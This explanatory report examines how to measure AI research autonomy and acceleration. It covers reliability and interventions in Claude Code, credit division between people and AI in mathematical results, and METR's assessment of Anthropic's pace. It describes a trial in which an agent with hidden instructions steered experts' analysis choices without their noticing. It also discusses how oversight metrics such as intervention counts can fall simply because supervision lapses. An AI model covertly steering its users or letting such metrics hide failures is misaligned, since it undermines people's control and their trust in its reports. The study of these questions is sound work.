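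Retries also require a way to recognise the successful attempt. Where checking is easy, as with whether a program runs faster, agents can get very far by trying repeatedly. When the best public models' 80% horizon was still around an hour, *My picture of the present in AI* claimed that agents with custom scaffolds and a great deal of computing power could often complete easily checked tasks that would take the best human experts many months. But if the agent can't tell which of five reports on sorted text is right, reliability stays at 36% and the company has to read four extra reports.

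### How people supervise Claude Code

Horizons measure what a system can do in a test without help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked instead at how long people leave agents alone. It analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. For each turn, Anthropic measured the time from when Claude started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

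Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cut-off for the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly rather than jumping when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes contributed as well as the models' ability. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the best Claude model for most of that period, was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, since METR's is human time on a task and turn length is elapsed time on a computer, but concludes that people could leave its models alone for longer than they do.

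People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude run and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also have given Claude harder work.

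Claude looks more autonomous with beginners if only interruptions are counted, even though beginners are the ones checking every step. If each approval also counted as an intervention, the ranking would reverse. The two counts measure different kinds of supervision.

The count is also hard to interpret because users interrupted for different reasons. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% they had already got enough help to continue by themselves, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Interruptions for these last three reasons give little evidence about whether Claude would have failed.

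Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it. These questions shorten Claude's turns and require a person to respond, so Claude would score worse on measures of duration or interventions. But an agent that asks which dataset to use is better than one that guesses and works for three days.

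The study's most informative result is that interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate matters because fewer interventions alone could just mean that staff had stopped paying attention. However, this evidence is imperfect because Claude judged which sessions succeeded.

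### Disengagements of self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars faced these problems years earlier. California required companies testing the cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, which are occasions when the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Apple's filing for 2018 shows how much the disengagement rate depends on which disengagements are counted. Apple reported roughly one disengagement per mile for the whole year. Partway through the year it began to count only "important" disengagements, and after that it reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles.

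The following year Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo about 13,000. Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million. Two more disengagements would have cut Baidu's figure to about 13,500. The ratio also didn't account for where the cars had driven, and an empty motorway is much easier to drive on than the middle of San Francisco.

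The count also depended on the safety driver. A nervous driver, or one whose employer says to take over at the slightest doubt, will produce more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car on the same street. A driver looking at a phone will produce none until something goes badly wrong. If the company removes the driver, disengagements of this kind disappear by definition, even if the car now sends remote staff several requests for help a day.

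Research agents are harder to compare than self-driving cars because an hour of agent work is a less uniform unit than a mile. The agent could spend that hour watching a healthy training run or deciding whether an odd result is real. A safety driver also usually finds out within seconds whether a takeover was necessary, while a researcher may need weeks to discover that a necessary intervention never happened.

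### Using the measures as thresholds

Suppose the sorted-text company must tell its regulator once its agents need fewer than one intervention in ten runs. Forty of every 100 runs go wrong. When researchers watch all of them, they catch 36 of the bad runs, so the company records 0.36 interventions per run and gets 96 good results. The researchers then get busy and watch only a quarter of the runs. They catch nine bad ones, and the rate drops to 0.09, which is below the threshold. The agents haven't improved, and the company now has 31 bad results that it doesn't know about.

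A threshold on duration has other problems. The test of sorted text takes two days to run on the chips, so an agent that starts it and waits has worked unsupervised for 48 hours, although it may have spent only a few minutes making decisions. If the company buys chips that are twice as fast, the duration halves. Better agents can also finish the same work sooner or split it among several copies, and Anthropic notes that both shorten turns. A condition such as "works alone for a week" could therefore become harder to meet as agents improve, unless people give them longer projects.

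Reliability is the best of the three measures for a condition about capability, but only if it is measured on a fixed set of tasks. If a company measures it on whatever work its staff assign that month, the success rate falls when staff start trusting agents with harder work. However, once companies have trained their models on tasks similar to those in the fixed set, scores rise by more than research ability does.

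Measurement errors in time horizons matter less for thresholds than the wide error bars suggest, because horizons have been growing so fast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes the date on which a model crosses a given horizon by only about four months. The choice of success rate matters more. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the crossing by seven to nine months, if the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, and requiring 99% delays it by roughly two years. A condition such as the proposed halt at a two-month horizon therefore needs to specify a success rate. It would also need a set of tasks that take people two months, with timings that the parties accept.

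Comparing two figures for any of these measures requires holding several things fixed. One is the task mix, including the tasks' length, the background knowledge they require and whether they come with a ready-made score. Another is what the agent may do without asking. In Anthropic's study, 12% of Claude's stops were requests for missing credentials or access and 11% were requests for approval. A company could remove many of those stops by changing its settings, without changing the model.

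The definition must also set a budget. An agent that may spend $50 and make one attempt counts as a different system from one that may spend $50,000 and keep the best of a hundred attempts. The budget should include the cost of checking the results, especially if people do the checking.

Finally, the rule has to define what counts as an intervention. Restarting a crashed server, answering an agent's question and rejecting a proposed step all change what happens next, so they should probably count. Reading a transcript without acting on it isn't an intervention, but the company should still record it, because a low count is much better evidence of reliability if someone was checking the work. It would also help to record whether each intervention corrected a mistake, supplied information or just changed the goal.

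With those terms settled, the sorted-text company could set a condition that is hard to meet by accident. The agent would work without interventions on fifty unseen projects, and at least 80% of its results would have to survive an independent repeat. Each project would take a skilled researcher about a week and have a stated budget and one final answer. The company could then ban interventions on a random half of its ordinary projects and let staff step in as usual on the rest. If the success rates are close, the agents don't need the help they are getting. If the supervised projects do far better, a falling count of interventions is a cause for concern.

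## Separating human steering from AI contribution in a single result

Counting interventions gives each one equal weight, but one well-chosen hint can matter more than a hundred restarts. When a person and an AI system produce a result together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and people assign credit inconsistently. In October 2026 Anthropic announced an algorithm "discovered by an internal research Claude model". A month later the Associated Press credited a mathematician at the same company, "with the help of" Claude (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The people may have done more in the second case, or the writers may have described similar work differently.

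### What people supply

Saying "the AI did it" can leave out a lot of human steering, meaning the choices people make to direct the AI's work. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines a proof that emerges after hundreds or thousands of prompts. People chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the exploration and selected the final argument. People also wrote the scaffold and have to check the answer.

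At the company that wanted to test sorted text, a manager might pick the question and an engineer might write the scaffold. A researcher might then suggest measuring difficulty by sentence length, choose the best of thirty reports, and notice that one of its charts is wrong. Even if the AI wrote all of the experiment's code, saying that it did the research would be misleading, because people made these other contributions.

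Some steering happens before a run starts, so counting interventions during the run misses it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes 13 trial runs in which agents proposed and chose their own research topics. When the instructions said that "problems of the AI era" were welcome, more than half of the topics that two models proposed concerned AI or tools for it. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, 31 of 37 topics in two runs concerned language models or research practice. A third model proposed four topics about AI or research practice in one run and none in the next, when the instructions named human researchers and practitioners as the readers. In another run, seven of 15 topics were about compression, storage and similar matters, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own resources. The agents chose the questions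 in all these runs, but people strongly influenced the choice, sometimes without meaning to.

A run with no human interventions could still follow one person's judgement throughout. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system for research on four-legged robots. The system stores a model of its user's research taste, including which kinds of tuning the user finds uninteresting, and four of its agents can query this model when they set the direction of the work.

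### Three questions about credit

People who argue over whether AI produced a result may be asking who did the work, whether the AI would have reached the result without the person, or how much skill the person needed. A good record of the run can usually show who did the work, but not whether the AI would have succeeded alone, because that depends on a run that never happened. How much skill the person needed depends on who else could have taken their place.

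The answers to these questions can differ widely for a single result. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic but isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents and found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. Sumner's messages during this time were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

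Claude did practically all of the mathematics. The result might still not have come without Sumner, because Claude's first session had ended in failure. But Sumner needed almost no mathematical skill, and a script that sent "keep going" every hour could probably have done the same job.

Human steering can also be important when the record contains only one brief message from a person. An agent at the sorted-text company spends three days on failed experiments, and a senior researcher reads the results and suggests in one sentence that the passages are too short. The agent does everything else, but perhaps only a dozen people in the company could have made that suggestion.

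### Dividing the credit

Credit for a result may not split into separate human and AI shares that add up to the whole, even with perfect information about what would have happened without each. Suppose a researcher working alone would solve a problem with probability 0.1, an AI system alone with probability 0.2, and the two together with probability 0.8. Removing the researcher lowers the chance by 0.6 (from 0.8 to 0.2), and removing the AI lowers it by 0.7 (from 0.8 to 0.1). These losses add up to 1.3, more than the 0.8 to be divided, because most of the success depends on both and is therefore included in both losses.

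The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over the orders in which they could join. If the researcher starts, they add 0.1 and the AI adds 0.7. If the AI starts, it adds 0.2 and the researcher adds 0.6. The researcher's average is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35 and the AI's is (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45, which sum to 0.8.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing. A contributor's share in two projects combined also equals the sum of their shares in each. These conditions are reasonable but optional. A company that already runs the AI may only want to know what hiring the researcher adds, which is 0.6, and not what would have happened if the researcher had started first.

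The shares also depend on how we count the contributors. Suppose two people split the researcher's job, with one giving hints and the other checking results, and neither helps without the other. The probabilities stay the same, but there are now six orders instead of two. The AI's share drops to 0.37, and the two people together get 0.43.

| Way of assigning credit | Human share | AI share |
|---|---|---|
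| Chance of success alone | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss if removed | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value, one researcher | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value, two people splitting the researcher's job | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Under the Shapley value, the AI gets more credit than the humans if one person helped it, and less if two people gave exactly the same help. A statement such as "AI made 56% of the contribution" therefore depends on choices that have nothing to do with the AI, though the Shapley value can still be useful.

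A threshold condition doesn't need to divide credit. If the condition is about research without people, the relevant number is the AI's chance of succeeding alone, 0.2. A regulator who heard that the AI deserved more than half the credit might think it could nearly manage by itself, when it would fail four times in five. For a condition about acceleration, the relevant number is the increase from 0.1 to 0.8 that comes from adding AI. A condition about human control depends on who made the decisions, and these probabilities don't include that information.

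How much skill the human steering takes also matters, because it determines how easily a company can supply it. If any programmer can raise the chance from 0.2 to 0.8, the company can hire hundreds of programmers, or perhaps get another model to do it. If only a few leading researchers can, the company can do only as much research as they have time to steer.

### How Google DeepMind grades autonomy

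Mathematics has the best records for studying these questions, because a problem has a fixed statement, a proof is a written object, and researchers can publish the prompts that led to it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which one agent proposes a proof, another looks for flaws and a third revises it. The paper suggests grading each AI-assisted result with a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance. H means primarily human work, C means a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A means essentially autonomous work. The numbers run from 0 to 4, where 0 is a student exercise, 2 is publishable research and 4 is a once-in-a-generation breakthrough.

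| Result | What people did | What AI did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for "eigenweights", constants in arithmetic geometry | Asked the questions and wrote the paper | All the mathematics | A2 |
| Inequalities about particles that repel each other | Worked out the proof in detail | Supplied the strategy and key ideas | C2 |
| Generalization of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős | Extended the theorem and completed the proof | Solved the original problem and suggested a generalization | C2 |
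| Speed limit for a type of decision-making algorithm | Proved a bound good enough for the purpose | Proved a sharper bound, which the paper used | H2 |

Feng and colleagues also publish "human-AI interaction cards", which list in order what the people asked and what the AI produced, with a link to the raw text. The card for the eigenweights has only three human entries, each asking for the formulas in another family of cases, so a reader can quickly confirm that nobody gave Aletheia a method. Such records help readers catch exaggeration. Feng and colleagues observe that AI companies have obvious reasons to overstate what AI did, and that mathematicians do too, since it brings them publicity.

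In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use and, as an example, discloses using a chatbot to recall forgotten words. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed the threshold for doing research on its own requires a full account of what humans did in the AI's project, whereas disclosures like this one describe what AI did in a human's project.

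The letters mostly reflect who did the work, but the definition of H also depends on what would have happened without the AI. Feng and colleagues gave the last result in the table an H partly because its human authors "could have supplied those parts themselves". This is hard to reconcile with their own account, which says that the mathematician Carlo Pagano and several colleagues had worked on the bound and that Aletheia's version was better than any of theirs. Feng and colleagues would also grade a result H if a conversation with an AI led a mathematician to a key idea but the AI proved nothing itself, even if the research would never have happened without the AI.

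Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes nearly the opposite rule, which subtracts from a paper's human credit every component that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. If either a person or an AI could have proved a routine step, Feng and colleagues treat it as a minor AI contribution to human work, while Guo gives the person no credit for it. In the worked example, Guo's rule would give the researcher a credit of 0.6. If next year's tools could solve the problem alone with probability 0.75, the same researcher would get 0.05 for the same work. Guo's rule may be a fair way to award academic prizes, but it doesn't describe what happened during the project.

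### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a public database of the hundreds of unsolved problems that Erdős left behind. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 that the database then listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it rated potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 correctly solved a version of the problem that Erdős clearly didn't intend, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the problem as Erdős intended it.

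As far as Feng and colleagues could tell, Aletheia was the first to solve two of those 13 problems completely and two others in part. For four more, it found a solution that somebody had already published, apparently without having seen it. For the remaining five, it only pointed to an existing solution. This classification is essential because "AI resolved an open problem" could mean that the AI proved something new or found an old paper.

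Feng and colleagues grade the new solutions A because people only corrected small errors in them, but they call the whole exercise "semi-autonomous". Aletheia did nearly all the work on each successful proof, while mathematicians sorted through 212 claimed solutions, about 6% of which were any good. A company could truthfully describe every result it publishes as autonomous even if its staff spent weeks discarding the others.

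These numbers come from a model that newer ones have far surpassed, so they are weak evidence of how often today's systems succeed. But selection is still a problem whenever people see only the successes.

### 3-SAT and Cohen–Lenstra

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no values can be chosen to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the values. For 27 years, most computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that assumption with an algorithm that Anthropic credited to Claude. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

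AI did much of the checking as well. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, and that other copies of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

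Despite the phrase "no human input", a person presumably chose 3-SAT for Claude to work on, but the problem is so famous that choosing it took no special insight. An internal OpenAI model independently found a similar result at about the same time, which is good evidence that the discovery didn't depend on any particular person at Anthropic. The provenance statement doesn't include the number of failed runs, so we can't infer from it how often the model would succeed at problems of this kind.

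In December 2026 Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s and predicts the statistics of certain objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the proof to a team of AI agents that ran on an internal version of Gemini 4 and were guided by Pagano.

"Guided" could describe very different amounts of human input. If Pagano only picked a case that seemed solvable and let the agents work on it alone, the result would probably deserve an A on Google DeepMind's scale. If Pagano supplied the central idea, or repeatedly told the agents which unfinished arguments to abandon, it would be a C. Pagano is also an expert in number theory, while Sumner had no mathematical training, so the two cases seem to have involved very different levels of skill.

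The agents had an expert available for Cohen–Lenstra, but that doesn't show they would have failed without one. Claude's single unaided success on 3-SAT also doesn't show that it could do without people on the next problem.

### Tests that would settle a case

The most direct test is to run the same system again without the hints. For Cohen–Lenstra, Google DeepMind could restart its agents with only the statement of the problem and see whether they still find a proof. It would need to use the original models, cut them off from the internet because the answer is now public, and run the test several times because one failure could be bad luck. Outsiders can't run this test while the companies keep the models to themselves. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to stop testing advanced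 problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

In a related test, Feng and colleagues gave the 13 successful Erdős prompts to an earlier agent with the same underlying model but without Aletheia's scaffold. It solved eight, using about twice as much computing power per problem, and it failed on the prompts for the eigenweights. This shows that those prompts didn't contain the answer and that the scaffold made a real difference. People wrote the scaffold, but it seems right to count it as part of the AI system because, unlike a hint about one particular proof, it works on the next problem without further human help.

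Replacing the expert with a novice tests how much expertise the person working with the agent needs. Suppose the sorted-text company runs each of 40 small projects three times: with the agent and its usual researcher, with the agent and a programmer who has never done AI research, and with the agent alone. The researcher and agent get 32 sound results, and the agent alone gets 8. If the programmer and agent get 30, the agent needs a person's help, but that person needs hardly any expertise. If they get 10, the researcher's expertise accounts for almost all of the difference between 32 and 8.

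Counting failed attempts would show how much selection was involved. If a company announces one remarkable result, it matters a lot whether the agent made one attempt or 700. It matters even more if an expert, rather than a program such as Lean, had to find the one success.

Finally, organizers can choose the problems in advance. Three of the papers in Google DeepMind's collection grew out of unexpected successes during wider testing, in which the AI made no progress on most problems. Feng and colleagues suspect that finding such successes takes a good feel for what AI can do, which is a human skill. A fixed list removes that skill from the test, because entrants can't swap a hard question for one that suits their model. A challenge called First Proof used such a list in February 2026, giving entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions (*The AI Revolution in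 Math Has Arrived*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### From mathematics to AI research

All of these tests could work for AI research, but the records are much worse than in mathematics and the checking is harder. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes agents that write proofs in Lean, which checks every step and returns error messages, and people step in only at the end. No program can check this way whether a company should train its next model on sorted text. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it addresses the right problem, and 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers failed to answer the intended question.

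A card with three entries would also give little information about most AI research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes work at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled proposals for code changes. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. If they can't tell what the agents did, they will struggle to tell which human message made the difference. The usual descriptions of human involvement don't help much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that developers often say they keep a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person checks or how often they are right.

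Experiments are therefore more useful than records here, at least for projects small enough to repeat. For example, the project on automated alignment researchers compared runs that started from a human's idea with runs that didn't, and found little difference.

Another experiment had the opposite result. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes an agent that repeatedly changed a training program to make a model's answers more appealing to people. The company then gave those results to the AI model behind the agent, in a session that a person steered for five minutes. In comparisons by 300 participants, the models the agent produced unaided did worse than chance, and only the steered session produced decisive wins. But the steered session could build on everything the agent had already tried, so the improvement can't all be credited to the person's steering. A fairer test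 would have given the agent one more session without a person. Prolific also makes its money by supplying human participants, so it has an interest in showing that people are still needed.

Judges must be able to recognise good results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers who had written the original papers behind two case studies reviewed the agents' papers. This is expensive, but such reviewers know the subject well enough to notice if an agent has avoided the hard part.

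### When the agent steers the person

People can also do less than the record suggests. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI development project, reports that people made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters and 93.4% of those about goals or scope. Over four weeks, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5. People kept the authority to decide, but each choice rested on more agent work than one person could inspect.

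The trial mentioned earlier, in which people followed their agents 86% of the time, tested how much such choices depend on the agent (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*). Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, each used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis, each between two defensible options, before recommending whether to expand or end the programme. One decision was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its yield per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

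A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly favoured the other one. The specialists didn't know about the coin. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched its preference about half the time.

People chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the other. Assuming nobody rejected an option just because the agent favoured it, 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option. A log of the session would still show a human making every decision.

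Asking the specialists wouldn't correct the log. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. So asking researchers whose idea something was, which is how most disputes over credit get settled, may not work for projects with AI agents.

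The trial's results should be read with caution. The participants were statisticians rather than AI researchers, and they had about an hour on a made-up problem. Someone who has spent years on a question probably has firmer opinions, although experience didn't reliably reduce the effect among these 50 people. The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, but that analysis was exploratory. The effect of the agent's preference about the recommendation itself wasn't statistically significant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

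Following the agent was also often sensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. When two options are equally defensible and the agent is usually competent, a busy analyst loses little by accepting its suggestion. The danger for AI research is that thousands of people may use the same model. If it suggests one way of testing for deception slightly more often than others, for example, much of the field could adopt that method, with each researcher believing they had chosen it independently.

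The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first won't be enough to keep the decision with the person, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. But if a company has its researchers write down their choice before they consult the agent, it will at least know what they would have chosen without the agent.

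## Separating AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress

Dividing the credit for a single proof or experiment between people and AI is hard, but a rule based on the speed of progress doesn't require it. A company can measure how fast its models are improving and estimate how much of any speedup is due to AI. Anthropic has relied mainly on this kind of rule since February 2026, when it stopped using an entry-level researcher as its benchmark.

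### What counts as double the pace

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D is met if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" for "reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D". Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, so a one-off gain wouldn't count.

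Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Its example combines training compute with the efficiency of training methods. If each normally triples in a year, the combined scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold scale-up. Doubling the 9 to get 18 would make the threshold too low. Because these gains multiply, we have to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where an 18-fold scale-up is only about 1.3 times the normal pace (log 18 / log 9).

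The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI helped much. Suppose the fastest past pace was 1. If good ideas were running out and progress would have slowed to 0.5 without AI, an AI that brings it back to 1 doubles the expected pace but doesn't meet the condition, because the company is moving no faster than before. If extra chips would have raised the pace to 1.5 anyway and AI lifts it to 2, the company doubles its old record but still doesn't meet the condition, because it is only a third faster than it would have been without AI.

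### Speed without autonomy, and autonomy without speed

Research can double in pace while people still make every decision, if AI assistants let them test far more ideas. Anthropic seems fairly close to this case. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes METR's autumn 2026 findings at the company as mainly about AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

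An autonomous system can also leave the pace of progress almost unchanged. Suppose a company's 50 researchers keep its chips busy around the clock with good experiments. The company then builds a system that does everything the researchers do, equally well, so it could dismiss all 50 without slowing down. But the chips were already fully used, so unless the system chooses better experiments, the models improve at about the old pace.

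Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses roughly this test to define full automation. AI has fully automated AI research if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure Cotra calls fairly arbitrary. The company with 50 redundant researchers passes, although its progress hasn't sped up. A company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI's help fails if its work would stop without them. It wouldn't even have reached the much earlier milestone Cotra calls "adequacy", at which AI can make some progress alone, however slowly.

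Anthropic's policy covers both companies, because a system that could replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost meets the threshold however fast research is progressing. A rule with only an acceleration condition would not cover the company with the autonomous system. That may be acceptable for a while if the concern is speed, but that company could accelerate as soon as it bought more chips, without hiring anybody.

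### No company without AI to compare

While their AI systems have improved, AI companies have also been buying chips, hiring staff and raising money, and people have kept finding new methods without AI's help. Any of these could speed up progress. In Anthropic's example of a year with 81-fold progress, chips would explain half of the extra progress if computing power and efficiency each grew 9-fold, and none of it if computing power kept growing 3-fold and efficiency grew 27-fold. A company can use its records of training runs to distinguish these cases, but the records can't show whether the 27-fold efficiency gain came from agents, a hundred new employees or one person's idea.

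The causes also affect one another. Agents run on chips, so a company that doubles its number of agents has also devoted more computing power to research. A new employee who directs twenty agents contributes more than one who works alone, and the agents may contribute more when directed by someone who knows which experiments to run. The losses from removing the causes one at a time can therefore add up to more than the whole gain, as they can when a researcher and an AI system solve a problem together.

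The cleanest comparison would be with a second Anthropic that had the same chips and staff but no AI. Rival companies can't serve as the comparison because they use AI too. Anthropic could ban AI in a random half of its teams for three months, but this would be extremely expensive, and the teams without AI would still benefit from code and findings that the other teams had produced with it. The experiment would also measure how fast teams work, which may differ from how fast the company's models improve.

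That leaves a comparison with the company's own past, combined with whatever its records and staff can reveal about the causes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR made this comparison between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

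Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what else Anthropic provided, including Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts for a future model. METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked to try unreleased models nor got the chance to. Brinsa points out that METR learned when each model became available to most employees. METR could therefore put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the released ones.

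Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarised this conclusion by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. This omission matters because a model can get much better at problems with clear answers without getting much better at deciding which experiment to run next.

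The main public evidence is a benchmark score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the scale itself, which has no natural unit. Suppose a company's best score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The pace has doubled if every point represents the same gain in ability, but if points above 110 are worth half as much, the pace hasn't changed. METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

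The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A factor of two lies well inside both of METR's ranges, so the benchmark evidence alone can't show whether Anthropic's pace had doubled.

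### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

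Read literally, Anthropic's wording sets two different requirements. The comparison with a company without AI requires AI to be responsible for a full doubling of the pace, while the clause about causes requires only that AI be responsible for a substantial share of a doubling. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 without AI. A pace of 2 is only about 1.7 times that, so the comparison isn't met even though most of the doubling is attributable to AI. If the pace had risen to 3 instead, with the same 80% share, the company would have reached 1.4 without AI. A pace of 3 is about 2.1 times that, so the comparison would be met.

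Anthropic could easily clarify this, and the answer makes a practical difference. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Cotra's summary of the condition mentions only the comparison with the fastest past rate. If that is the whole condition and METR's central estimate is right, the conclusion is reasonable.

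Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. Zinner notes that METR also could not share forecasts for future models.

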